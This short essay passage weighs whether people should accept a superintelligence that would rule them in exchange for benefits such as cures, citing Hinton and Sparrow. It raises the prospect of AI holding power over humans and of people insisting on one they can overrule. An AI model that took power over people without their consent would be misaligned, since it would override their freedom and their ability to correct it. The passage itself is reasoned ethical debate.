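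Unlike the wolves, people can discuss a superintelligence before anyone builds it. They can refuse it, or insist on one that they can overrule. But Hinton expects AI to bring much better drugs and cancer treatment, and if people refused, some would die for lack of them. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become a machine's pets. A dying patient might well accept a guardian in return for a cure, but she could consent to give up only her own freedom, and a superintelligence would also rule her neighbours and their grandchildren.
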